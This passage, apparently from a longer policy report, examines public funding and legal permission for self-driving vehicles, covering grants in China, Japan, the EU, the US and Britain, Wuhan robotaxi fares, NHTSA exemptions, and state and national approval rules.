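Oversight can change that chance. Suppose that inspections take three months and halve the chance of a backlash to 5 per cent. The early launch would then save 175 lives directly and lose 150 in expectation, a net gain of 25 lives, compared with a net loss of 100 without inspections. If the inspections took just as long but did not reduce the chance, the net loss would be 125 lives. In this example, whether oversight makes an early launch worthwhile depends on how many failures it prevents and how long it takes.

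## Public money for pilots, research and fares

Governments have mostly funded research, trials and roadside equipment for self-driving vehicles, and have only occasionally subsidised passengers' fares. The sums are usually small compared with what companies spend. Britain's main programme offers up to £150 million by 2030. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost about that much every nine days in the third quarter of 2026.

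### Who pays, and for what

In China, much of the money comes from cities and their industrial zones. 北京经济技术开发区, a development zone in Beijing, pays companies 6 yuan (about 85 US cents) per kilometre for tests in public services such as buses, taxis, deliveries and street cleaning, according to its guide for applicants, *2026年智能网联汽车公共服务领域示范应用奖励办事指南*. The 2026 round covers distance driven in 2025, and no company can receive more than 3 million yuan a year. A company reaches that limit after 500,000 kilometres, about what seven cars would cover in a year if each drove 200 kilometres a day, so the scheme can support a small trial but makes little difference to a large robotaxi fleet.

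Research grants can be much larger. In a consultation draft, *深圳市关于促进智能网联汽车产业高质量发展的若干措施*, the Shenzhen municipal government offered to pay 40 per cent of the cost of developing core equipment, up to 200 million yuan. National ministries mainly choose where trials take place. In July 2024 they named 20 cities and groups of cities, including Wuhan, for pilots that connect vehicles to roadside equipment.

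Japan's grants go largely to local services, many in places short of bus drivers. With national support, the town of Eiheiji opened the country's first Level 4 passenger service in May 2023, using small carts on a former railway line. The service stopped that October after a cart touched an unattended bicycle, and resumed the following March. The transport ministry supported 62 local projects in the 2023 fiscal year and 99 in 2024, and the government wants services in at least 100 places by the 2027 fiscal year. Most of the funded vehicles still had a driver on board, so the number of grants is a poor measure of how many services are self-driving.

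The European Union mainly funds research by groups of companies, universities and cities. Its current partnership with industry can receive up to €500 million from the EU between 2021 and 2027. An earlier project, SHOW, received about €30 million and tested shared automated vehicles in some 20 cities, usually with staff on board. In March 2025 the European Commission announced about €1 billion of joint public and private investment over three years and at least three cross-border test sites.

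In 2019, the US government awarded eight demonstration grants of $7.0 million to $8.4 million each to universities, state transport departments and local bodies, rather than directly to robotaxi companies. The University of Iowa used its grant to test an automated shuttle on a 47-mile rural loop. Detroit's grant led to a free shuttle for older and disabled residents, which started in 2024 with an operator on board. The 2021 infrastructure law added $100 million a year until 2026 for new transport technology, but automation is only one of eight kinds of eligible project.

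#### Britain's unspent money

Britain's £150 million programme for connected and automated mobility, CAM Pathfinder, had given £18 million to 37 projects by July 2025, according to Bdaily's *Driving innovation with £150 million CAM boost* (2025). By August 2026 its portfolio had grown to 49 projects and just over £29 million, according to *Government funding unlocks groundbreaking vehicle developments* (2026) from Zenzic, a company that government and industry set up to coordinate the sector. Less than a fifth of the £150 million had therefore gone to projects.

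The government had hoped to spend faster. In October 2025 it opened three funding rounds worth £36.5 million (Awan, 2025, *UK government announces £36.5m investment in CAM projects*). The Enable round offered up to £15 million for as many as six trials of services. The Demonstrate round offered up to £20 million for as many as 15 technology projects, according to its *CAM Pathfinder* page from Innovate UK, the national innovation agency. Only two Enable projects and seven Demonstrate projects won. Grants were capped at £4 million for Enable and £2 million for Demonstrate, so the winners received at most £22 million of the £35 million on offer. Either there were too few good applications or the assessors were strict.

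Little of this money pays for robotaxi rides. The funded projects include a winter gritter, an airport vehicle, a radar system and a set of automated excavators. The closest to a robotaxi is a Nissan project to test a specially equipped electric car in Cambridge. Business Quarter's *Nissan takes autonomous driving research onto UK roads* (2026) describes it as a £3 million programme. Because Demonstrate grants are capped, the partners must be paying at least £1 million of that themselves. According to Zenzic, a separate, smaller round has funded a study of how self-driving private-hire vehicles could work in London.

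### What made Wuhan's rides cheap

Apollo Go's fares, which made it famous in the summer of 2024, were low mostly because of Baidu's own discounts. A Bloomberg report in Fortune, *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), describes one trip of almost 10 kilometres that cost the passenger about 14 yuan after "a company discount of almost 26 yuan". The discount was therefore nearly two-thirds of the full fare of about 40 yuan.

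The next table compares that trip with other published fares, all in yuan.

| Source | Trip | Full fare | Passenger paid | Ride with a human driver | Robotaxi as share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Almost 10 km | About 40 | About 14 | About 42 (premium) | 33% |
| CNN | Lowest base fare | Not given | 4 | 18 | 22% |
| Qianjiang Evening News | 9.2 km | 54.77 | 17.23 | Not given | – |
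| Cai and Wang | 4.7 km, rush hour | Not given | 10.42 | 12 | 87% |

The base fares come from CNN (2024). The bill in Qianjiang Evening News (2024) was for one Apollo Go passenger, possibly in another city, and showed a 69 per cent discount.

Cai and Wang describe Wuhan's fares as "highly subsidized" and about a third of taxi rates, but do not say who paid the subsidy. Their own sample trip was only 13 per cent cheaper than a taxi. Part of the difference arises because Bloomberg's "one-third" compared the fare with a premium ride on Didi, China's largest ride-hailing service. The ordinary ride in Cai and Wang's example cost about 2.6 yuan a kilometre, or about 26 yuan for a 10-kilometre trip. Compared with that, Bloomberg's passenger, who paid 14 yuan, would have saved a little under half rather than two-thirds.

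The robotaxi fares also differ, at 2.2 yuan a kilometre for Cai and Wang's trip and 1.4 for Bloomberg's. Short trips usually cost more per kilometre, and Cai and Wang took their prices from the evening rush hour. Baidu may also have cut its discounts between July and the survey that October, or the survey may have left out personal coupons. "A third of taxi rates" therefore fairly describes some heavily promoted rides in mid-2024, but not what every passenger paid.

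Baidu had a commercial reason to lose money on these rides. According to Sixth Tone, it aimed to make the Wuhan service profitable by 2025, and its newest car cost 200,000 yuan to build, 60 per cent less than the previous model. Fortune reported that JPMorgan analysts doubted the plan and called the service's finances "discouragingly deep loss-making".

Public money helped prepare Wuhan for the service. The national industry ministry and the city jointly set up a test zone, and by May 2020 they had equipped 28 kilometres of open road with sensors and communications, according to 陈 (2020) in *国家智能网联汽车（武汉）测试示范区项目分享*. That year one of Wuhan's development zones proposed awards of up to 200 million yuan for eligible companies, according to China Daily's *WHDZ incentivizes development of intelligent connected vehicles* (2020). Baidu may have benefited from both, but there is no evidence in either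 source that the city subsidised passengers' fares.

A general grant could still have made discounts easier to afford, since a company that receives money for testing has more of its own left for coupons. The Beijing scheme's 6 yuan a kilometre would more than cover the discount of about 2.6 yuan a kilometre on Bloomberg's trip. But Apollo Go had some 500 cars in Wuhan, and at 200 kilometres a day each they would have reached Beijing's annual limit in five days. The evidence suggests that Baidu paid for the cheap rides, while public money paid for some of the roads and perhaps some of the development behind the service.

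### The economic case for subsidy

#### Safety for other people

A passenger who chooses a safer vehicle also protects pedestrians and cyclists, who pay nothing for it. Economists call this an external benefit. Passengers do not take it fully into account, so they choose the safer vehicle less often than would be best for everyone, and a subsidy can correct that.

The argument depends on the vehicles being safer. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers. This supports the argument for Waymo's vehicles, but not for those of every company that might apply for a grant.

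Even a large safety benefit justifies only a modest subsidy per mile. About 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads in 2023, when vehicles covered some 3.2 trillion miles, which is one death for every 440 million miles. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million. A vehicle that never killed a pedestrian would therefore produce a benefit of about 3 cents a mile:

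$13 million ÷ 440 million miles ≈ $0.03 per mile

Counting injuries and people in other cars would raise the figure, perhaps several times over, but Beijing's payment comes to about $1.35 a mile. Payments that large make more sense as support for an experiment than as a reward for safer travel.

#### Access

Self-driving vehicles could give more independence to people who cannot drive because of age, disability or cost. The Detroit shuttle shows that a city can design a service for them. Public support for making the vehicles accessible is also strong. In the BMG survey of Britain that Highways News reported, only 11.5 per cent of respondents thought it unimportant whether disabled people could use robotaxis.

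This is a better argument for helping particular passengers than for helping the industry. A city could give disabled residents vouchers for any accessible taxi, whether or not it has a driver. Self-driving taxi operators would then receive public money only where they offered the better or cheaper service. Some passengers also need help getting to the door or securing a wheelchair, which a vehicle with no staff on board can't provide.

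#### Learning

The first operator to run a self-driving bus finds out what insurance costs, which junctions cause trouble and whether passengers will come. Other operators can use what it learns without paying for the trial. If companies expect that, too few will go first, so there is a case for the public to share the cost.

The argument for subsidising learning applies only to knowledge that spreads to other companies. The fall in the cost of Baidu's cars suggests that companies learn as they build more, but Baidu keeps most of the gain and so already has a reason to invest. A grant that requires the winner to publish its results can pay for shared knowledge that the market might not supply.

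### The case against

#### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Some subsidies only raise a company's profits. Waymo expanded with private capital, and a grant for cars it already planned to buy would not put any more cars on the road. Officials call the change a grant causes its "additionality".

The best evidence on this comes from the energy industry, where the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed research grants from the US Department of Energy. In a 2017 paper, she found that a first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, with the strongest effects among younger firms. The much larger second-stage grants had little effect. If the same holds for self-driving vehicles, small awards to new companies will achieve more per pound than large ones to established companies. The British programme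 has supported both kinds of company. An earlier round included the delivery company UPS and the self-driving developer Wayve, according to BusinessCloud.

#### Driving jobs

Public subsidies for robotaxis may help put taxi drivers out of work. One Wuhan taxi company complained in 2024 that the technology "makes the lower class hungry" and asked for tighter limits on where the cars could go, Fortune reported. The city then had about 24,000 taxi drivers and 500 robotaxis. Even if each robotaxi had replaced two drivers, about 4 per cent of those jobs would have gone. But many other people in Wuhan drive for ride-hailing apps, and falling fares can cut drivers' earnings long before anyone loses a job.

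The objection is weakest where operators can't find enough drivers. A self-driving bus in rural Japan may replace a service that would otherwise close. A grant for the same bus would have a different effect in a city with many underemployed drivers, so the local labour market matters more than the technology.

#### Fewer bus passengers

Cheap robotaxis may attract people who would otherwise take the bus, which would add traffic and reduce bus income. In Highways News, transport economist John Siraut says that ride-hailing apps in New York enlarged the combined taxi and private-hire market by around 50 per cent and made congestion worse. Those cars had drivers, but passengers care about price and convenience whoever is driving.

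In Cai and Wang's sample trip, a bus passenger paying a 2 yuan fare would have to pay another 8.42 yuan to save 15 minutes by robotaxi. If a subsidy cut the robotaxi fare to 4 yuan, a third of the taxi fare, the passenger would pay only 2 yuan more than the bus fare to save the same time, and many more people would presumably switch.

This is an argument against subsidising robotaxi fares across a whole city. It is a weaker argument against subsidising self-driving buses, or rides to a railway station from an area without buses.

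### Conditions on the money

A government that pays for a trial can ask for things that the law does not require. Applicants for the 2019 American grants, for example, had to share data to inform regulators and offer controls and apps that people with varied abilities could use.

Beijing's zone attaches stricter conditions to its payment per kilometre. Companies must submit test data every quarter and connect their vehicles to the zone's monitoring platform, according to 北京经济技术开发区. They are ineligible if they had a major safety accident during the year, or if they had a major "public opinion incident" (重大舆情事件). The rule on public opinion incidents gives companies another reason to avoid accidents, but it also discourages them from disclosing any that happen.

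Some funding conditions protect the budget rather than public safety. Shenzhen's procedure for vehicle grants includes site inspections, special audits and public notice of the intended winners, according to the city's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology (深圳市工业和信息化局). These steps can catch a company that exaggerates its costs, but they cannot replace tests of how its vehicles drive.

### One British grant from application to final report

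The Greater Cambridge Partnership, which runs local transport projects, announced in August 2026 that its bus trial had won £3.88 million from Enable. According to its statement, *Cambridge wins £3.88m to bring self-driving buses a step closer* (2026), the money is for longer trials on two existing routes, a test on a guided busway, and research into ticketing, safety, accessibility and passengers' views of the service.

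The trial is at an early stage. According to Zenzic, its buses had provided just over 2,000 journeys and covered 700 miles since June 2025, a distance Waymo's Californian fleet covers in about three minutes. Zenzic says the project aims to move from Level 3 to Level 4, so the buses are not yet self-driving in the strict sense. Enable's other winner was the excavator project.

#### Applying

Innovate UK's Enable funding round opened on 20 October 2025 and closed on 17 December. Under the rules on its *CAM Pathfinder* page, each project had to run a live trial for 18 to 24 months, led by the organisation that would run or directly benefit from the service. Companies that only wanted to develop technology could not lead. For a trial on public roads, applicants had to name the partner legally responsible for how the vehicle drives and the one responsible for operating it when nobody on board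 is in charge.

The scored questions covered the market, the budget and the team as well as safety. In up to 600 words and a two-page appendix, applicants had to explain:

- how they would identify hazards and build a safety case, the structured argument that a service is safe enough
- how they would test the vehicles
- what data they would collect, and who could see it
- how they would arrange insurance.

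They also had to explain how they would publish a summary of the safety case. Trials on public roads had to follow the transport department's code of practice, and projects had to have any required permits before they started. No rule explicitly required accessible vehicles, although the Cambridge project plans to study accessibility.

The grant covered only part of a company's costs. For work close to market, a large company could claim up to 25 per cent and a small one up to 45 per cent. For earlier industrial research, the limits were 50 and 70 per cent. A large company with £1 million of near-market costs would therefore have to pay at least £750,000 itself, which discourages it from proposing a trial it does not believe in.

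#### Choosing the winners

Three independent assessors scored each application. Government economists then judged whether it was good value, using a formula set out for applicants in Innovate UK's *CAM Pathfinder* (2025), a briefing on the round:

benefit-cost ratio = expected benefit to the UK economy ÷ cost to the government

The economists reduced the expected benefit if the project was risky or might have gone ahead without the grant. As a simplified example, a project might ask for £3 million and predict benefits of £12 million. If half of those benefits would have happened anyway, and the project has a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit is £3 million, equal to the grant, giving a ratio of 1. Applicants could support their case with evidence such as a bank's refusal to lend.

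The benefits in the formula are jobs and research that helps other companies. Applicants could count only research and manufacturing jobs. The formula does not include reductions in road deaths, easier travel for disabled people or the loss of driving jobs, although applicants could describe wider effects elsewhere. It therefore measures a trial's merit as industrial policy much more directly than its merit as transport policy.

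Shortlisted teams gave a presentation of up to 30 minutes in February 2026, then answered questions for up to 45 minutes. The interview score replaced the assessors' earlier score.

Zenzic helps applicants prepare their bids, advocates for them and later monitors the results of the whole portfolio. Winners also pay it 3.5 per cent of their grant, which would be about £136,000 for Cambridge. Independent assessors and government economists limit the risk of favouritism, but Zenzic still has a financial interest in the continuation of the programme it monitors.

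#### Spending and reporting

Winners normally have 90 days to complete the paperwork, according to Innovate UK's *General guidance*. They agree who will own any inventions, submit a plan for using the results and pass financial checks. During this period Innovate UK assigns a monitor, who has to approve the plan. Innovate UK issues the formal offer letter once all this is complete. After the project starts, the monitor meets the team regularly and reports back on its progress.

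Innovate UK's standard terms (2025) give the funder a good deal of control over the money. The funder pays quarterly, after the partners have spent the money and provided evidence of the spending, and withholds 10 per cent until the project is complete, which would be £388,000 for Cambridge. To receive that final payment, the partners must submit a final report, a last claim and an independent accountant's report within 90 days of finishing. They must also keep records for ten years.

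Innovate UK can also suspend payments immediately, or end the grant and reclaim what it has paid, though the recipient has 30 days to respond. These powers give the partners a strong reason to deliver the safety case and data they promised. But the monitor checks the project's progress and compliance with the grant terms, not how each bus drives. If a bus kept braking dangerously, Innovate UK could stop paying for the trial, but it would need a regulator or the operator to take the bus off the road.

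## Permission to operate

The Cambridge bus project won public money, but a company also needs legal permission to run a bus with no one in the driver's seat. For a robotaxi company, this permission is usually worth far more than a grant, because older traffic and taxi laws assume that a person is driving. Requiring permission also gives officials a say in where the cars go, how many there are and what the company has to prove first.

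Governments differ widely in who gets a say over whether self-driving vehicles can operate. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while in Britain a public body has to approve them before use. Cities can block a robotaxi service in Britain, but not in Texas or California.

### Federal rules for cars, state rules for driving

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, and the states license drivers and write traffic laws. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that each new model meets every applicable standard and can sell it without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

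Self-driving software fits neither half of this arrangement well, because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job. No federal standard yet covers how well it drives, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls can meet all the federal standards even though no federal official has checked how it handles a junction. Waymo's current cars have steering wheels, so they do not need the extra federal approval that cars without them need (Transport Topics, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*).

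States are free to act where no federal standard exists. Where one does, federal law requires any state standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance to be identical. California can therefore require several permits for driverless operation, and Texas can require much less, but neither could require larger mirrors, because a federal standard already covers them.

### Exemptions and the cap

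A company whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Special exemptions cover research, demonstrations and similar uses, but they don't allow a company to charge for rides. NHTSA issued these special exemptions for more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles between 2016 and 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

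General exemptions do. Before granting one, NHTSA has to publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest. The application also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
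- The exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing its safety.
- Compliance would stop the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

The overall safety condition suits a robotaxi with no steering wheel. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. If the 16,000 cars Waymo plans to add by the end of 2027 had no steering wheels, adding them under this cap would take more than six years.

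Delay has restricted companies as much as the cap has. General Motors applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel, and still had no decision when it abandoned the vehicle in July 2024. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, tried to avoid the exemption process by certifying its own vehicle, which also has no steering wheel, in 2022. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after a standoff of about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

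In September 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption from federal vehicle safety standards. More than a hundred people and groups commented, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Several disability organisations and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the application, and organised labour criticised it. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

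Zoox's permission to operate came with conditions, and Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main ones. Zoox has to keep trained remote staff available at all times, stay off the road in bad weather and refuse unaccompanied children under eight. It also has to send NHTSA monthly reports, and the agency can order the whole fleet to stop.

NHTSA puts the detailed limits in an "operational authorization", which it can widen or tighten without reopening the exemption. The agency argues that fixed conditions make little sense for software that may start in one small area and later drive across a whole city. That is a fair point, but outsiders will probably have less chance to object when Zoox asks for a larger service, because officials designed the authorisations to change quickly. The public could comment on Zoox's exemption before the agency granted it.

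NHTSA has set terms for where and when Zoox's vehicles may drive, but has no comparable terms for Waymo's much larger fleet. This is because Waymo's vehicles, unlike Zoox's, have steering wheels, even though nobody in a Waymo is supposed to touch the wheel.

### The federal framework of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 the Department of Transportation and NHTSA announced their current framework for self-driving vehicles, and most of the changes since then have made it easier for companies to enter the market. NHTSA opened special exemptions to American-built vehicles, trimmed its crash-reporting rules and reorganised the process for general exemptions. In July 2026 it issued a rule that allows a general exemption to cover vehicles a company has already built.

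The agency is also rewriting the standards. In 2026 it proposed changes for vehicles without manual controls, covering gear displays, windscreen defrosting and wiping, tyre labels and brakes. The brake proposal would remove the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control but keep the same stopping distances. Covington notes that the proposal does not address whether the software brakes at the right moment.

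In March 2026 NHTSA began work on the first federal performance standard for self-driving software, and it is backing a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for it, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Such a standard has to be objective, meaning that a manufacturer can run the test and know whether its vehicle has passed. Writing such a test is easy for stopping distance but much harder for whether a car behaves sensibly around a cyclist and a double-parked van.

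NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it has updated the older standards. The cap of 2,500 would then no longer limit those vehicles, without any vote in Congress, and new ones would also be free of the conditions that come with an exemption. In September 2026 the agency hoped to finish the updates "in the coming months". If the performance standard takes years longer, companies could for a time build unlimited numbers of wheel-less robotaxis with no federal test of how they drive, and only the states would decide whether the software was ready.

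The Biden administration had proposed a voluntary national programme, AV STEP, to cover part of that gap. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, noting that companies expected few participants and that safety groups thought a voluntary programme too weak. Both criticisms could equally have supported making the programme compulsory.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could raise the cap, and it could bar the states from making their own rules. Three bills from 2026 bear on self-driving vehicles.

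| Bill | Main effect | Furthest vote found |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | National safety rules for self-driving vehicles, with pre-emption of state laws | 12–11 in a House subcommittee |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | A one-year deadline for NHTSA to decide exemption requests | 48–1 in a House committee |
| BUILD America 250 Act | National safety rules for self-driving lorries and other commercial vehicles | 62–2 in a House committee |

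The proposal to raise the cap is the boldest and has apparently made the least progress. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* describes a draft by Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that would have raised the cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year. The committee later approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, according to the tracker CongressDocket. But Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, found that the act had no major provisions on self-driving vehicles. A deadline for answering would still have helped General Motors, which waited more than two years.

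Congress is more divided over whether federal law should override state laws on self-driving vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act would do this, set safety standards and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Earlier versions failed in 2017 and 2021. The current bill would also create a national crash database and stop states from demanding the same reports separately, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted against the bill in February, but still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

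Companies want one national set of rules because fifty state sets cost more to follow and may conflict. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, asked senators for a comprehensive federal framework on behalf of the industry's trade association. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called some of the House proposals "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local protections.

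Much of this argument depends on timing. Drivers in California would lose little if a demanding federal standard already existed when the state's rules were replaced, but if Congress removed those rules first, drivers would be relying on a standard that nobody has written. Under current law, a finished NHTSA standard would override state standards on the same aspects of performance, so the industry could get part of what it wants without a new act.

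Self-driving lorries have been less controversial. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers must show, in a documented safety case, that a self-driving lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would require a human operator on board when such vehicles carry mainly children or certain hazardous materials, and would fund training for drivers and mechanics. Peters and colleagues point out that federal law already overrides state rules on the safety of commercial vehicles, so the bill extends an existing arrangement. That and the bill's $580 billion of transport spending probably help to explain why it passed by 62 votes to 2.

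Supporters hoped to send it to the president before the existing transport law expired on 30 September 2026, according to Trucking Dive. But in August, Baker Donelson said the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The cap was still 2,500 when Tesla launched the Cybercab in September.

### Texas: a licence the state can take away

From 2017, Texas let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel without state permission, provided the cars were registered and insured, carried a recording device, met federal standards and could obey traffic law. Senate Bill 2807, enacted in June 2025, added a permit requirement. The law took effect that September, but the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles could not enforce its final rules until 28 May 2026, according to Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026).

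A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver now needs an authorisation from the department. It has to state that its vehicles:

- can obey Texas traffic law
- comply with federal law, including the vehicle safety standards
- have an on-board recording device
- can bring themselves to a safe stop if the self-driving system fails
- are registered and insured.

The company must also give the Department of Public Safety a plan for how police, fire and ambulance crews should deal with the vehicles. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to cases where robotaxis blocked emergency crews.

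Texas does not run its own driving test, so a company willing to make these statements can start quickly. The larger change is in oversight after a company starts, because before the law there was no authorisation that the state could revoke. The motor vehicle department can now amend, restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation, and members of the public can file complaints on its website, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

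Some critics think this is too little. In June 2025 a group of Democratic legislators from the Austin area asked Tesla to delay its first robotaxi service until the new law took effect, but Tesla started that month. SAVE-US has since promoted the idea of revoking Tesla's authorisation until the company proves its robotaxis safe. That would in effect require evidence checked by someone else instead of the company's own statement.

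The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told a Texas Senate committee in August 2026 that three months was too short to judge the programme, and that lawmakers should concentrate on collecting good data. It particularly valued the state's reviews of complaints about serious injuries and deaths.

The request for data is sensible, but deaths are too rare to show soon whether the cars are safer than human drivers. If all 420 vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas in September drove 200 kilometres a day, they would cover about 31 million kilometres a year. At the human rate of roughly one fatal crash per 105 million kilometres, the fleet would have one about every three and a half years. Even at three times that rate, a year could easily pass without a death. Texas would learn more, and sooner, from minor crashes and near misses.

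### California: permission in stages

California makes a company apply again each time it wants to take a larger risk. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls driving on public roads through three permits:

1. **Testing with a driver.** A trained employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over.
2. **Driverless testing.** The company must define where and when the vehicle can drive by itself, keep a communication link with remote staff, give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle and notify the local authorities where it will test.
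3. **Deployment.** The company can offer the vehicles for public use, within approved limits on roads, speeds and weather.

Companies also need $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. Those that carry the public need a further permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. Its pilot permits allow free rides, and its deployment permits allow paid ones. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must show how it will protect passengers.

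Getting permission can take years. Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. Its cars improved a great deal in between, so the permits did not cause the whole delay. In 2025 the DMV proposed also requiring a minimum test distance at each stage, of at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. This requirement would slow every company down, but the same proposal would promote self-driving lorries by allowing heavy ones on the state's roads, which earlier rules had banned.

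A minimum mileage requirement is easy to check but a poor test of safety, because a car can cover 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads without being tested in a city centre. The requirement is more useful for screening out companies with very little experience than for proving that the others are ready.

### When a city objects

In California and Texas, a city cannot refuse a robotaxi service that the state has approved. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire and transport officials had objected that the cars interfered with emergency crews. Texas law goes further and bars cities from regulating self-driving vehicles.

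Cities still control their own property. San Francisco owns its international airport, so Waymo needed a separate permit to pick up passengers there, and the airport granted it in September 2025. Otherwise, a city mostly has to persuade other authorities to act. By July 2026, San Francisco was taking its complaints about Waymo to Washington after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

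Washington, D.C., is not part of a state, so its council decides whether to allow self-driving vehicles. A bill to allow them stalled in committee in November 2026 while members and activists argued over jobs and safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026). Taxi drivers in San Francisco may have the same fears, but their city council has no such bill to vote on.

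There is a reasonable case for deciding at state level. Robotaxi trips cross city boundaries, and different rules in a dozen small towns could make a regional service impossible. A state agency can also afford engineers that a town can't. But problems caused by a bad service, such as a blocked fire engine or a jammed street, affect one place, and a state official may hardly notice them. Most Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say, but in Texas and California, cities have little more than a chance to comment on robotaxis on public streets.

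### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system for approving self-driving vehicles. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because drunk and tired drivers pull the average down. British courts already convict people of careless driving when their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. But most respondents in the British survey by Tennant and colleagues wanted a higher standard than this.

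The Act divides responsibility according to who controls what:

- An **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives.
- A **user-in-charge** is a person in a position to take over a vehicle that may need them to. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and has to take over when the vehicle properly asks.
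- A **licensed operator** oversees journeys on which there is no user-in-charge, and deals with problems such as breakdowns.

Someone riding in a robotaxi is only a passenger, so the company is responsible if the car runs a red light. This helps the industry, since few people would ride in a self-driving vehicle if its driving could give them a criminal record. It also gives the regulator an obvious party to punish. The Act makes it an offence for a company to give false or misleading safety information, and senior managers can be liable as well as the company.

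Passenger services need a separate permit, which can last up to five years and exempts them from the taxi, private-hire and bus rules that assume there is a driver. Before granting one, officials must consider whether the service would help them learn how to serve older and disabled passengers. If the service resembles a taxi, they also need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority (Transport for London in the capital), which gives British cities a veto that San Francisco lacks.

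Britain has already run passenger trials, but with staff on board. The best known, CAVForth, carried bus passengers across the Forth Road Bridge near Edinburgh from May 2023 until February 2025, when its operators ended it after disappointing passenger numbers. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward small commercial pilots with no safety driver to spring 2026. It planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The early start gives officials some experience before they finish the rules, but participating companies will also be well placed to influence the rules.

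### The European Union, Germany and China

European Union rules govern the approval of a vehicle's self-driving system, and each member country decides where the vehicle may operate. Under a 2022 EU regulation, a national authority can approve a fully automated vehicle after examining the manufacturer's safety management, test results and monitoring plans. The original rules covered only small series of at most 1,500 cars of one type a year, a tighter cap than the American one. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted global rules for self-driving systems with support from the EU, Britain, China, Japan and the United States. Covington cautions that the vote does not bind American companies until NHTSA issues its own rules.

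Under Germany's 2021 law for Level 4 vehicles, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area where it will run. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the software can't resolve a situation. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every journey continuously. If they did, a driverless service would save little labour.

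In China, city governments issue most of the permits that robotaxi companies need. A company usually starts by testing with a safety driver on board, then tests with nobody at the wheel, then carries passengers, and finally charges fares. It needs separate approval for each major step. National guidance from December 2023 requires at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis, and the city government has to agree to the arrangement. The national government approves vehicle models through a separate pilot, and it issued the first permits, for two Level 3 cars, in December 2025. A city that issues permits may also subsidise the local industry, which creates a conflict between overseeing the industry and promoting it, even if no law calls this a dual mandate.

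### The Cybercab in Texas, California and Britain

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It is already in service in Texas, but it could not yet carry paying passengers without a driver in California and would need several approvals in Britain.

| | Texas | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the vehicle | Tesla's federal self-certification | Federal self-certification or an exemption | Official approval before use |
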